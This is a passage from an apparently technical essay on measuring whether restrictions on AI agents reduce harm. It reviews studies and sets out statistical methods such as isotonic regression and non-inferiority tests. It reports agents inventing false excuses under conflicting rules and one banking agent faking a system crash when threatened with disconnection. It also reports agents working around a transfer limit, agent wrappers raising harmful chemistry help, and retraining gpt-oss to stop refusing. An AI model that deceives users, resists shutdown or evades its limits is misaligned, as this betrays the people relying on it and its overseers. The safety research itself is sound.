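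Accurate feedback did not solve the problem either. The team tested each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the actual result instead of a prediction. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because an action that is safe by itself can still lead to a violation later. Enforced checking also used 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

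### Instructions that cannot all be followed

Developers often write an agent's rules separately and assume that it can follow all of them at once. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied what happens when it can't. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, as a customer service agent in a simulated bank. It had to help the customer, stay in character and keep its rules secret, but software prevented it from opening the billing records the customer wanted. A second model played the customer, who grew increasingly frustrated. The researchers then tightened the rules in stages, leaving the agent fewer and fewer truthful replies.

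| Truthful replies still open | Turns | Turns with a fabricated excuse |
|---|---|---|
| all | 360 | 0 |
| all except sharing data | 60 | 0 |
| no data to share, and no stepping out of character | 240 | 14 |
| none | 240 | 71 |

The last two rows come from eight 60-turn sessions, and the agent fabricated excuses in six of them. In a separate run, where it had no data to share and could not step out of character, it blamed a slow handover to a "billing module" that was not mentioned in its prompt. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, the agent preferred honest replies to stalling, and stalling to fabrication.

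The agent also misbehaved under the loosest rules, revealing information from its prompt 62 times and stepping out of character 26 times in those 360 turns. The next stage stopped the leaks, but the agent began to cite "audit restrictions" that were not in its prompt. The researchers regard this as a borderline case and leave it out of the count. A bank might well prefer invented excuses to leaks, since they may do less damage than leaking a customer's data. With the added constraints, a metric would rise if it counted only fabrications and fall if it counted only leaks.

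No reported trial varied only whether the agent had an honest way out, but two results bear on its effect. The researchers tested the agent in five roles within the bank. When it had no data to share and was not allowed to step out of character, it fabricated excuses in four of them. The exception was the compliance officer, whose formal manner let the agent say "I am not authorised to comment" without breaking any rule. Once the researchers removed every honest way out, the agent fabricated excuses in that role too.

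In the other test, the agent received the correct billing figures partway through a conversation. It used them if it had not yet made anything up. After one fabrication, it acknowledged the figures but still claimed that the system had problems, and after two or more, it ignored them. The test covered six conversations, one for each combination of timing and strictness, so the pattern could be a coincidence. If it is real, an operator should provide the honest exit from the start, because offering one later may not help.

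The prompt in the strictest setting also partly encouraged the behaviour, because it included examples and cut-off error messages that the agent completed into full stories. The study began after a banking agent in an uncontrolled test faked a system crash when a user threatened to end its connection, but no similar faked crash occurred in the controlled sessions.

### Enforced blocks on forbidden tool calls

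Ordinary program code can enforce some rules without any prediction. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer requesting the cancellation. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They reviewed 126 safety and security requirements for three agents and judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly always with simple checks.

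The agents then ran with and without the checks. The prompt contained the full set of rules both times, so the comparison is between instructions alone and instructions backed by enforced blocks.

| Agent and number of tasks | Model | Runs breaking a covered rule, instructions only | Tasks completed, instructions only | Tasks completed, with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
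| Airline service (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, user presses for a violation (50) | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the blocks in place, the rate of covered violations is 0% in every row. The team did not measure this rate, which follows from the code rejecting every call that breaks a covered rule. The experiment's findings are the violation rates without blocks and the effect of the blocks on useful work. Task completion did not fall in any of the tests, and the improvements for the in-car assistant and the medical agent are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a rejected call returns a message explaining which rule it broke, so the agent can try again in a permitted way instead of finishing with the wrong result.

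The zeros also don't show whether a blocked agent does some other kind of harm, like the office agent that switches from email to a public website. The in-car benchmark partly checks this with a separate score for following the whole policy, judged in part by a language model. That score rose from 0.83 to 0.97. But code can enforce 17 of the policy's 18 rules, so the score would miss most harm that the policy doesn't mention.

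One comparison in the study comes close to a pure restriction. The medical agent originally had general-purpose tools that could send any request to the records system. Hong and colleagues replaced these with eight narrower, single-purpose tools and added no blocks. The measured share of runs that broke a covered rule fell from 39% to 23% on ordinary tasks, and from 78% to 62% when the user pressed for a violation. Task completion fell from 64% to 59%. The narrower tools also had different descriptions, which the model reads, so the smaller range of possible requests may not explain the whole difference.

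### Adding tools, skills and scientific software

Other teams made agents more capable and tested whether this increased harm. Their results also suggest what might happen if an operator removed the added capabilities.

In the conference paper *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) placed two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. To study the effect of tool access, they compared runs where the models could only reply in text with runs where they could also make transfers, for a total of 1,500 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation, meaning a forbidden or attempted transfer when the model had the tool, or advice that broke the policy when it had only text.

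| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tool | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

A model without the tool can't transfer money, so the absence of transfers in text-only runs is again guaranteed by the setup. Llama never advised breaking the limit in text, but it often tried to break it when it had the tool. Mistral did not show this effect: it made no forbidden transfers on plain requests, and its violation rate in emergencies was the same with and without the tool. The abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, which contradicts the paper's figures for Mistral. Some agents also found ways around the limit without being prompted to.

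*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on skills, which are written procedures for common tasks such as publishing a post or recovering from an error. The team gave skills to agents built on five models and then made 316 harmful requests drawn from three benchmarks. The skills contained no harmful instructions, and the agents kept the same tools and permissions. The average share of runs with an unsafe action rose from 43.1% to 53.4%, with increases for every model on every benchmark. Accuracy on ordinary tasks also rose by 10.3 points on average.

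Some individual requests became unsafe when the agent had skills, and others became safe. With Qwen3-30B, 50 of the 151 safe runs became unsafe, while 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. An agent that behaves randomly would produce some changes in each direction, but chance alone would not make them so lopsided.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether any extra text would have had the same effect. With randomly chosen skills, the agents' average unsafe rate was 43.4%, almost the same as with no skills. Unrelated descriptive text of the same length lowered it to 39.1%. The increase therefore depends on skills that fit the request. In tests on Qwen3-30B, removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills reduced the unsafe rate by 8 to 19 points, depending on the benchmark. The agents could already carry out every unsafe action before they received the skills, so the relevant skills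 increased realised harm without changing the worst case.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested a larger addition. They ran four GPT models alone and inside five scientific systems, each of which surrounds a language model with its own instructions, tools and sequence of steps. They used 50 harmful chemistry requests, each put in four ways, which gave 80 comparisons between a model in a system and the same model alone. The share of requests that produced harmful help was higher inside the system in 54 comparisons, lower in 15 and the same in 11.

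When the researchers made the requests plainly, the rate of harmful help rose in only 10 of 20 comparisons. The average increase was 9.5 points, but most of this came from one system, DrugAgent, which raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72%. GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in the study, gave no more harmful help inside any of the five systems than alone. When an automated attack rephrased each request based on earlier answers, the rate rose in 19 of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2% alone to 38–60% inside the systems, and even GPT-6-Luna's rose from 2% to 8–30%.

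Greater competence can't be the whole explanation, because DrugAgent lowered GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62% to 28% while making it far more likely to help with harmful requests. Access to tools doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When Lee and colleagues switched off the tools of another system, Biomni, and repeated the automated attack, the rate of harmful help rose from 56% to 60% with GPT-5.5 and fell from 28% to 22% with GPT-6-Luna. Those changes amount to two and three requests out of 50, in a single trial each, so either could be noise. But even without tools, both models helped with far more harmful requests than the 2% they helped with outside Biomni.

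An operator who removed a tool because of the average result might therefore see no benefit. The wording and sequence of steps in the software around a model can affect the model's behaviour, and disabling a tool leaves most of that software unchanged.

### How enforced and unenforced constraints compare

Zhang and colleagues also tested a checker that reviews each tool call before it takes effect and ends the run if it finds the call unsafe. For Qwen3-30B with the added skills, the checker reduced the share of runs with an unsafe action from 86.7% to 44.0% on household tasks, from 30.7% to 6.9% on online and tool-use tasks, and from 66.2% to 20.0% on computer tasks. Adding skills raised the unsafe rate by 7.9 to 15.4 points without the checker, depending on the benchmark, and by at most 5.3 points with it.

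The table groups the main results by type of constraint. The figures for Zhao and colleagues are averages over the four models on digital tasks, and those for Zhang and colleagues are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Constraint | Study | Safety result | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Dai and Wang | abnormal runs: 69% to 27% | 49% to 42% |
| Advice | Zhao and colleagues | safety score: 70.8 to 70.3 | 86.8 to 85.0 |
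| Enforced block | Zhao and colleagues | safety score: 70.8 to 77.5 | 86.8 to 83.2 |
| Enforced block | Zhang and colleagues | unsafe runs: 61% to 24% | 70% to 64% |
| Enforced block | Hong and colleagues, in-car assistant | covered violations: 21% to 0%, by construction | 59% to 72% |

Only the two rows for Zhao and colleagues compare advice and blocking directly, and blocking did better. The other rows differ in their tasks and definitions of harm, so they can't establish a ranking. Dai and Wang's instructions had a large effect without enforcement, perhaps because they were written for the kinds of trap in the test tasks. Hong and colleagues' agents also had written rules, but broke them in at least a fifth of runs.

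The effect on useful work probably depends on what happens after a block. The checker used by Zhang and colleagues ends the run, so a single false alarm loses the whole task. Hong and colleagues let the agent read the reason and try again, and their agents completed more tasks than before. But the two designs also differ in accuracy, because checking who owns a ticket leaves less room for error than judging whether an action is safe.

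The studies also differ on whether a blocked attempt counts as a violation. Yu, Carroll and Bentley count it because the model tried to break the rule, while Zhang and colleagues don't, because nothing happened. Not counting blocked attempts is right for measuring realised harm, but it makes any block that catches something look effective.

A checker can stop an agent from achieving a harmful goal but act too late to prevent every unsafe action. On the computer tasks, the checker cut the share of runs in which Qwen3-30B achieved the harmful goal from 55.4% to 3.1%, but the agent still carried out at least one unsafe action in 20.0% of runs.

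## Why an estimate can rise when the true risk has not

An estimate from elicitation is a lower bound on the true worst case, and how far it falls short depends on how hard the evaluator searches. A difference between the estimates for two configurations can therefore reflect a difference in the searches as well as in risk.

More testing narrows the gap between estimated and true worst-case risk but never closes it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose AI system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. Random testing is especially weak at finding rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just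 under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. They recommend attacks designed to defeat the particular system instead. They also warn that some defences disrupt an attacker's search method but leave the harmful inputs in place, which lowers the estimate without reducing the true worst-case risk.

### How developers search for the worst case

OpenAI tried to find the worst case for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Testing the model as released would have been misleading, because it scored 0 on one set of questions about creating biological threats by refusing to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology with a web browser and on hacking challenges.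 On the questions it had refused, the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. It barely improved at hacking, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may still have missed the model's full capability, since their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Measured capability also depends on the number of attempts. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges at least once.

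"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared a retrained gpt-oss with rival open-weight models that had not been retrained, so it underestimated the rivals' worst cases. This imbalance was tolerable because the aim was to find out whether gpt-oss added much risk, and the extra effort could only make gpt-oss look more dangerous. The same imbalance would mislead an evaluator who tested an agent lightly, added a constraint, and then tested the new version thoroughly, because the estimate could rise even if the true risk had not.

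Published comparisons of attacks have a similar problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack got 392 tries at each harmful request and in effect needed only one to work, while the older one was judged on a single final answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

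In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to estimate what a larger search would find. They measured the probability that each of many requests would produce a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Let $p_n$ be the level of this probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. They found that $-\log p_n$ shrinks by roughly the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold, so they fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in the test and extended it to larger $n$.

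Suppose the top request in 100 succeeds 0.1% of the time ($10^{-3}$) and the top request in 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time ($10^{-2}$). The exponent has shrunk from 3 to 2, a factor of 2/3. Applying the same factor again gives about 4.6% for the top request in 10,000 and 13% for the top request in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. An evaluator who has tested two configurations with different numbers of requests could use this method to compare them at the same number of requests. But with errors of this size, she could not tell whether a restriction had halved a risk.

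Newer methods estimate the probability of rare behaviour more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sample answers from that version, and reweight them by how likely the original model is to give them compared with the unsafe version. For example, if half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate of harmful answers is 0.01%. Finding one harmful answer by sampling the original directly would take 10,000 answers on average. The method can still miss harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives.

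*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how likely a prompt is to make each of twelve models consume extreme amounts of resources. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution as well as the model. So if an evaluator tests two configurations with different prompts, the estimate can change even if the system has not.

### Chance and uneven searches

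Suppose that 1% of attempts to make the office agent leak customer records succeed. The owner adds a restriction that closes off half of the routes, so only 0.5% now succeed. The leak is still possible, so the worst case is 80 both before and after. The evaluator makes 100 independent attempts on each configuration. Her chances of finding the leak at least once are

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%.$$

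| Where she finds the leak | Probability | Apparent effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| both configurations | 25% | none |
| only without the restriction | 38% | the worst case fell |
| only with the restriction | 14% | the worst case rose |
| neither | 22% | none |

The more constrained system therefore looks worse about 14% of the time. In 38% of cases, the restriction seems to have lowered worst-case risk when it has not, and an evaluator is less likely to question that result because she hoped for it.

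As the search grows, these false alarms become more common before they become rarer. With 10 attempts on each configuration, the constrained system looks worse only 4% of the time, because the evaluator seldom finds the leak. The rate peaks at nearly 15% with about 80 attempts and falls to 0.6% with 500. Searching more after the restriction than before it also raises the rate, which reaches 28% with 100 attempts before and 300 after.

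These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed.

A restriction can also raise the estimate by letting the evaluator test what remains more thoroughly. Suppose she divides 100 attempts equally among an agent's ten tools, and one of the tools produces a serious harm in 5% of attempts. With 10 attempts on that tool, she finds the harm 40% of the time. If the owner removes five of the other tools, the danger stays the same, but she makes 20 attempts on the harmful tool and finds the harm 64% of the time. In comparisons of the agent before and after the restriction, the constrained agent looks worse 38% of the time and better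 only 14% of the time.

Scoring errors can also make estimates differ. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers defeat in half of their attempts. An automated judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but its estimates of the attack success rate average 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because it wrongly counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more successful attacks on the second. A constraint that changes the style of an agent's refusals could have this effect.

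### When the estimate is an upper bound

Some evaluators report the highest rate of harm that their results leave plausible. If harm occurs at rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule puts an upper bound on how often harm occurs, not on how severe it can be, but an evaluator can still use it to say how confidently she can rule out a severe harm at a given frequency.

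Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test runs without causing harm, which puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on its rate of harm. The owner then adds a restriction, and the new version completes 300 runs without causing harm, which puts the bound at about 1%. The bound is ten times higher only because the new version had fewer test runs. Less testing makes a system look more dangerous when the estimate is an upper bound, but tends to make it look safer when the estimate comes from elicitation.

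The evaluator can reuse the 3,000 earlier runs only if the restriction cannot make harm more frequent. Suppose it only ends the run when the agent attempts a forbidden action, and that stopping there is harmless. Then no run does more harm than it would have without the restriction, and the 3,300 clean runs put an upper bound of about 0.09% on the new rate of harm. If the agent can try something else after a block, the evaluator cannot tell from the old runs what it will try. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider a similar problem in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They note that engineers have long used the failure history of older hardware to assess its replacement, but that doing the same with software raises difficulties.

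Upper bounds are often too optimistic because test runs resemble one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies the safety system of a nuclear power plant and finds that assuming independent, identically distributed tests can make reliability assessments extremely optimistic. Kaur's rough correction for prompts that come in families of $m$ paraphrases, with correlation $\rho$ between their results, is to divide the number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If the 3,000 runs consist of 120 requests in 25 wordings each, with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 880 independent runs, and the bound is closer to 0.3% than to 0.1%.

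### Carrying results over

If every constraint is a pure restriction, the evaluator can correct an estimate that is too low by using results from other configurations. Suppose she finds a run with a harm of 50 in configuration $D$, which is more constrained than $C$. The same run is possible in $C$, because $B(D) \subseteq B(C)$. If her search of $C$ found nothing worse than 30, she should raise that estimate to 50. In general, the corrected estimate for $C$ is the highest estimate for $C$ itself or for any more constrained configuration she has tested:

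$$\hat{R}^{+}(C) = \max_{D \supseteq C} \hat{R}(D).$$

The corrected estimates are monotone. Any configuration that counts towards the maximum for $D$ also counts towards the maximum for $C$, so the value for $D$ cannot be higher than the value for $C$. The estimates are still lower bounds, since every run they rely on is possible in $C$. The formula raises them no more than necessary, because under a monotone metric the value for $C$ must be at least as high as the value for every more constrained configuration.

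The same reasoning applies to attacks on image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues define worst-case performance by the most damaging change an attacker can make to an image within a size limit. A higher limit still allows every change that a lower limit allows. If an attack does worse at the higher limit, its search has failed, and the evaluator can reuse the changes that worked at the lower limit.

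Before relying on the formula, the evaluator should replay the harmful run in the less constrained configuration, because the constraint may not be a pure restriction. Rerunning the prompt is a weak test, because she would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. She should instead carry out the recorded actions one at a time and check that each one works and has the same effect. If she can read the model's probabilities, she can also check how likely the model is to choose those actions in that configuration. Jones and colleagues calculate the probability of a specific answer this way, without waiting for the model to produce it.

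### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression is a standard statistical method for fitting values that must follow a known order. It finds the ordered values closest to the data by squared distance. When two neighbouring estimates are out of order, it replaces both with their average, weighted by the amount of data for each.

The table applies both methods to the office agent, with no outbound network (N), read-only files (R) and human approval of payments (A). The isotonic regression weights every configuration equally.

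| Restrictions in force | True worst case | Worst harm found | Highest value carried over | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| N | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| N, R | 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| N, R, A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging is a mistake here because the evaluator has seen the agent cause a harm of 50 with the network off, so 40 is certainly too low for the first two rows. Carrying the 50 over uses everything she knows, but it does not account for the leak she never found or the wrong payment she missed with N and R in force.

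Averaging works better for rates, which can be too high by chance as well as too low. Suppose 2 of 100 runs are harmful without a restriction and 10 of 300 with it, for rates of 2% and 3.3%. Isotonic regression pools the data and gives 3% for both. Taking the maximum would tend to select a rate that was too high by chance. If all eight configurations of the office agent had a true rate of 2%, and the evaluator ran each 100 times, the highest observed rate would average about 4%, and she would report that rate for the unrestricted agent.

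Isotonic regression on rates assumes that restrictions never make realised harm more frequent. This assumption is false for an agent that uploads a report to a public site when its owner bans emailed attachments.

### When a correction hides a real harm

Both methods remove every apparent violation, including the real ones. For example, the filter that blocked an insurance application after the agent had cancelled the old policy raised the worst case from 80 to 90. If the evaluator carries the 90 over to the agent without the filter, she reports 90 for both, while isotonic regression gives 85 for both. Either way, the filter appears harmless, and the unfiltered agent's estimate rises because of a harm it could not have caused. A replay without the filter would have revealed the error, because the application would have gone through.

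The same thing happens when a restriction removes a protection, for example when read-only files stop the agent from repairing a disk fault. In the run that does the damage, the agent leaves the faulty records unchanged. An evaluator who replays only the agent's actions might conclude that the harm was always possible, although the unrestricted agent would have restored the backup. To count such repairs, she has to let the agent respond to the fault during the replay.

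Carrying over the maximum can be correct for the worst case but hide an increase in realised harm, as it would for the agent that switches from email to the public site. The evaluator should therefore publish the original estimates beside the corrected ones. This also helps readers trace scoring errors, since one false positive in the most constrained configuration would raise the estimate for every other configuration.

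### Diagnosing an apparent violation

When the estimate is higher for the more constrained configuration, the evaluator can check five possible causes. More than one may be present.

1. **Noise.** She reads the records of the harmful runs to rule out scoring errors, then repeats both tests with the same model version, prompts and number of runs. For rates, she needs a significance test, and often far more data than she has: Kaur calculates that reliably detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each configuration. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report rates without confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell whether a small difference means anything. A confirmed severe harm is not noise even if it happened only once, because it shows that the behaviour is possible.

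2. **Weak search.** She replays the harmful run in the less constrained configuration. If it works there and does the same harm, the earlier search missed it, and she raises the old estimate. She also tests her search method on a system known to have the harmful behaviour. If the method usually fails to find it there, finding nothing elsewhere means little. For an upper bound, she compares the number of runs behind each figure.

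3. **An unsuitable formula.** She recalculates both scores from the same runs, using the maximum harm and the total harm per request. If neither rises, the cause may be a formula that is not monotone, such as the average severity of harmful runs.

4. **A constraint that is not a pure restriction.** If the replay fails, she looks for the step that depends on the constraint, such as a blocked action that leaves a task half finished, or an employee who shares a password to avoid approval requests. If the harm could not have happened without that step, the constraint has raised the true worst case and the owner should redesign it. The evaluator should not carry the result over.

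5. **A changed choice.** If the replay works but the agent chooses the harmful behaviour much more often under the constraint, the worst case is unchanged and realised harm may have risen. She compares the total harm over the same set of ordinary tasks in both configurations. If it has risen, the owner can lift the constraint or block the harmful substitute as well.

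## Testing one restriction on a system that varies

Suppose the owner of the office agent bans emailed attachments and wants to know whether the agent now does more harm. She can learn almost nothing from one run with the ban and one without, because the agent can treat the same request differently each time. Before she counts anything, she has to define "no more harm" for a system whose results vary.

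As before, $X_C(\omega)$ and $X_D(\omega)$ are the harms without and with the constraint in a scenario $\omega$, which includes the agent's random draws. The property then has three versions:

- run by run: no run does more harm with the constraint than the same run would have done without it, so $X_D(\omega) \le X_C(\omega)$ for every $\omega$
- in distribution: for every level of harm $t$, exceeding it is no more likely with the constraint, so $P(X_D > t) \le P(X_C > t)$, which statisticians call stochastic dominance
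- in a summary: one chosen measure does not rise, such as the rate of severe harm or the average harm in the worst 5% of runs

Each version implies the next if the chosen measure is monotone and depends only on the distribution. The reverse is not true. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common, and the agent causes a harm of 50 on the first kind and none on the second. A constraint that swaps these results leaves the distribution unchanged but makes half of all runs worse. Or suppose the agent leaks records (a harm of 80) in one run out of 100, and a constraint stops the leak but causes a wrong answer (a harm of 5) in ten runs out of 100. Expected harm falls from 0.8 to 0.5, but the chance of some harm rises from 1% to 10%, so stochastic dominance fails.

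### Why nobody can observe the run-by-run version

Each run happens either with the constraint or without it, so the evaluator never sees both outcomes for the same run. The overall harm rates only limit how many runs the constraint could have made worse. If 5% of runs are harmful without the constraint and 7% with it, the constraint must have turned at least 2% of runs from harmless to harmful. It could have done so to as many as 7%, if it also prevented harm in all of the 5% that would otherwise have been harmful. If both rates are 5%, the share of runs it made worse could be anything from 0 to 5%.

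Shared random seeds seem to avoid this problem. A seed fixes the random numbers a model uses to draw its tokens, and the evaluator can give both configurations the same task and seed. If the constraint is a filter that leaves the prompt unchanged, the two runs should be identical until the filter first blocks something, which removes a lot of chance variation. In the best case, every seed that leads to harm without the filter also leads to harm with it, and about 300 pairs of runs are enough to distinguish a harm rate of 5% from one of 7%. Without pairing, the same comparison takes about 1,740 runs in each configuration.

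But running both agents with the same seed doesn't reveal what a run would have done without the constraint. Suppose each seed produces a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the unrestricted agent does harm when $u < 0.05$. The restricted agent might do harm when $u < 0.07$ or when $u > 0.93$. Its rate of harm is 7% either way, but in the first case the constraint makes 2% of runs worse and improves none, while in the second it makes 7% worse and improves 5%. Which case the evaluator sees depends on how the software happens to turn random numbers into text.

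Seeds also help little when the constraint changes the prompt, for example by adding an instruction, because the model's probabilities differ from the first token onward. Many hosted models do not accept a seed. Even at temperature zero, Bjarnason and colleagues' agents gave different results from one round to the next.

Branching from a saved state is often more practical. Suppose the evaluator has 2,000 recorded runs without the filter, and the filter would have blocked something in 60 of them and changed nothing in the rest. She restores the system to the moment before each block and lets the agent continue 20 times with the filter and 20 times without it. If harm follows 40% of the time with the filter and 10% without, the filter raises the harm rate by 30 percentage points in 3% of runs, which raises the overall rate by 0.9 points. This method still compares distributions, but it uses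 the new runs only where the filter makes a difference.

### Checking a relation when no answer is known

An evaluator rarely knows how much harm to expect from an agent on a given task. Software testers handle such cases with metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program gives the same answer for $1.3$ and $1.3 + 2\pi$. The method dates from a 1998 report, now available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020).

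Monotonicity fits this pattern. The related inputs are the same scenario $s$ in configurations $C$ and $D$, and the relation is

$$h(D, s) \le h(C, s).$$

Most metamorphic relations require two outputs to be equivalent, whereas this one only limits the direction of any difference. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a metamorphic relation as a property that any correct system must have, so a violation indicates a fault. But here realised harm can rise without any fault in the software, as when the agent switches from email to a public site. A violation then means that the ban backfired, and the evaluator still has to find out why.

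Guderlei and Mayer extended the method to programs with random output and called it statistical metamorphic testing. The tester runs the program many times on each of two related inputs and compares the two sets of outputs with a hypothesis test. They tried it on a program for a standard statistical function. In *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, Yoo applied it to a program that uses a partly random search to choose features for a product's next release within a budget. Reordering the list of features should not affect the quality of the result, so Yoo compared the scores from both orderings. Yoo also stresses that a faulty program may pass the test on one problem and fail it on another, which is a reason to test a constraint on many tasks.

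Yoo's procedure returns "pass" whenever the hypothesis test finds no significant difference, so a tester who runs the program only a few times will nearly always get a pass. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) instead tests whether the probability that related cases pass is above a set minimum, to give statistical confidence that failures are absent.

### What large studies of language models found

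*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports 561,267 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. The tests used 36 relations, such as the rule that paraphrasing a text should not change the model's answer. On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The team checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that 62% were real errors. Many of the false alarms came from problems in the altered input. For example, a tool meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul".

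The team then ran 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Only 28% failed all ten times, and 39% failed in at most half the runs. Cho and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a major concern, because most failures recur. That is reasonable for someone looking for errors, but an evaluator who judged a constraint on a single pair of runs would often get a different answer from another pair. The team reran only the failures, so the study doesn't show how many of the passing tests would have failed on another attempt.

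In about 27% of all tests, the model satisfied the relation even though its original answer was wrong. A monotonicity test has the same limitation. It measures the effect of a constraint, not the safety of the agent, so an agent that leaks records equally often with and without the constraint passes.

Automated scoring greatly overcounted failures in a study of newer models. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) turned 97 harmful requests into 1,836 variants and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19. In most of the others, the new wording had lost the harmful intent or the model had not really complied.

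Repeating the tests would not have exposed these mistakes. More runs reduce errors due to chance, but a judge that misreads a certain kind of reply is likely to keep misreading it. When the researchers sent each flagged variant four more times, the judges again classified about 80% of the replies as compliance. In Cho and colleagues' study, too, false alarms were about as likely as real errors to fail all ten times (23% and 21%).

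Flagged cases are also less reliable than the tests as a whole. In a sample of all the variants, 89% kept the original's harmful intent, but only 28% of the flagged variants did. A person therefore most needs to check the runs that make a constraint look harmful, and should check the harmful runs from the unrestricted configuration just as strictly.

Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies and found that researchers often run each test once or only a few times. They recommend repeating runs, testing for significance and comparing whole distributions.

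### A design for one restriction

To test the ban on attachments, the evaluator collects scenarios that resemble the agent's real work, including many in which it has to send a file. She runs every scenario equally often with and without the ban, so that a difference in harm cannot come from one configuration getting harder tasks. If she also searches for harmful behaviour, she searches equally hard in both configurations.

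The evaluator assigns the runs to time slots at random. If she tested the unrestricted agent in the morning and the restricted one in the afternoon, a model update at noon would look like an effect of the restriction. She starts each run from a fresh copy of the files, accounts and memory. The people who score the runs should not know which configuration produced them, although an error message about the restriction may reveal it. She counts every run, including those in which the agent gave up, because leaving out unfinished runs would change the denominator.

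Before the first run, she writes down which harms she will count, how many runs she will do and the largest rise she would tolerate, called the margin $\delta$. The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm matters, and it has to be above zero because no finite sample can rule out an arbitrarily small rise. If she chose it after seeing the results, she could always pick a value that they satisfied.

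Let $p_C$ and $p_D$ be the true rates of harm without and with the ban. To show that the ban does not raise harm by the margin or more, she has to reject the hypothesis

$$H_0: \; p_D \ge p_C + \delta.$$

This test requires evidence that the ban does not materially increase harm. Medical researchers call it a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a new drug is not materially worse than an old one. The test is one-sided because a large fall in harm would not count against the ban.

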